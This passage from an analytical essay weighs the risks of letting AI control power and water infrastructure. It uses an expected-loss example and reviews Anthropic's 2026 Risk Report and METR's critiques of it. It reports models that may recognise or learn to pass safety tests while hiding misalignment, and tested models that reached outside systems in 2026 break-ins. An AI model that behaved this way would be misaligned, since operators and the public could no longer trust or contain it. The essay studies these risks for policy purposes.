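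The hypothetical two-week power cut that the German parliament considered would be reason enough for caution about AI in infrastructure if AI made it noticeably more likely, even if none of the permanent outcomes followed.

### When rare failures outweigh frequent ones

Suppose 1,000 water companies use conventional controls and together have 200 local failures a year. Each costs $1 million, so the expected loss is $200 million a year. A shared AI controller would halve the number of local failures to 100, but would add a small yearly chance, *p*, that all 1,000 companies fail at once. Suppose the cost then rises to $50 million for each company, or $50 billion in total, because no neighbour has tankers or engineers to lend. In millions of dollars, the expected yearly loss with AI is

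100 + 50,000*p*.

| Assumed chance of total failure in a year | Expected loss with AI | Expected loss without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $105 million | $200 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $150 million | $200 million |
| 1 in 500 | $200 million | $200 million |
| 1 in 100 | $600 million | $200 million |

If the annual probability is 1 in 100, the AI controller's expected loss is three times that of the old equipment, and a single kind of event accounts for five sixths of it. Yet in 99 years out of 100 the controller would look twice as good. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the controller is in fact better. The choice therefore depends on a probability that no water company could measure.

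The choice also depends on how much worse simultaneous failures are. If each company lost only $1 million even when all of them failed, the total would be $1 billion, and the AI would be the better choice unless *p* exceeded 10% a year. Sienicki and Sienicki state the general rule that the expected total is the sum of the expected losses, whether or not the losses are correlated. Rare large failures dominate that total when the damage grows faster than the number of sites, as it does when the victims were relying on each other for help.

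Experience would resolve the uncertainty slowly. Suppose experts consider 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 equally likely. The expected loss with AI is then $375 million, so the old controls are the better choice. Ten years without a total failure would lower the chance that 1 in 100 is correct only from 50% to 48%. The expected loss with AI would fall below $200 million only after about 230 years without a total failure, and the supplier would have replaced the model many times by then.

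This supports step 4 well, because it shows why a trial period cannot replace other evidence of safety. But it gives no reason to prefer 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, so a cautious person and an enthusiast can both use the same formula consistently and reach opposite conclusions.

### What delay costs and what the argument would restrict

Delaying the use of AI can also harm people. If the true chance of total failure in the example is 1 in 1,000, each year without AI costs $50 million on average, and with real water supplies part of that loss would be illness and death. Old equipment can also contribute to a large failure, as the FAA's ageing network and Spain's manually switched reactors did. Attackers who use AI will not wait for their targets to finish testing.

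These are good arguments for modernising old systems but weaker ones for adopting general AI, because both problems have simpler remedies: modern network equipment at the FAA and an automatic switch in Spain. A utility can modernise and still postpone deciding whether to let a general model control its pumps. Modernisation also carries its own risk, since the ground stop began during an upgrade.

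The argument also supports narrower restrictions than people sometimes draw from it. Because its steps concern systems that many essential services depend on, they give a reason to limit how much live control of power and water any one model may hold, and to require a fallback that works without that model. They give little reason to stop research, and some reason to protect it, because step 4 calls for better tests and better ways to look inside models. Kolt and colleagues likewise expect less severe risks from AI that operates in a closed environment. Bianchi and colleagues cite Perrow's division of dangerous technologies into those society should abandon and those it should redesign, and they put AI in the second group.

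The break-ins of 2026 complicate this division between use and research. Testers were evaluating the models, and a wrong setting or a deliberate internet connection let them reach the systems they entered. No company had deployed them there. A rule about which AI a waterworks may install would not stop a model under test elsewhere from reaching the waterworks over the internet. So the argument also applies to research to some extent, as a reason to isolate models strictly during training and testing.

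An argument for a general AI slowdown needs premises beyond those about network failures. Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now want a slowdown because they think humanity could soon lose control of AI. Their case rests mainly on how fast models are improving and how they behave. Someone could accept or reject that case whatever they believe about power grids.

### Whether anyone can show safety in advance

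Step 4 requires a demonstration, and the most detailed public attempts come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers several risks, including *misalignment*, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that severe unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from most remaining misalignment. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. The rating for this risk had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

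METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

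That is a weak demonstration of safety for step 4. A new dam may be safe while its reservoir is nearly empty, but this does not show that it will hold when the reservoir fills. If limited ability is the main reason for confidence, the demonstration will no longer apply as models improve, and infrastructure operators are likely to want the improved models.

The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing. The review also concerned catastrophe from misaligned models, so it does not address whether a model could run a pumping station reliably.

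METR remained uncertain even with more access. In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive private data, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but it also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold is of limited use as a warning if well-informed reviewers cannot be sure whether a model has passed it. In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

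Outsiders are in a worse position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep useful information from other developers. The reason is understandable, but a regulator or power company reading the assessment has to take much of it on trust.

Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks there is a more basic problem than access. She argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a model may score well on safety tests only because training taught it to pass them. She also thinks companies' claims are too general for anyone to cleanly confirm or refute. She would prefer that companies and outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence, rather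 than check the claims companies make now.

If step 4 requires proof that a general model will behave well in every situation, it amounts to a ban on wide use in infrastructure for an unknown period, because nobody can currently provide that proof. On a more modest reading, the operator must show that a particular service stays safe whatever the model does. The pumping station's operator could meet that standard for the hospital's last valve by fitting a mechanical lock, but could not meet it for an agent allowed to rewrite the station's software, because nobody can list in advance everything the agent might change.
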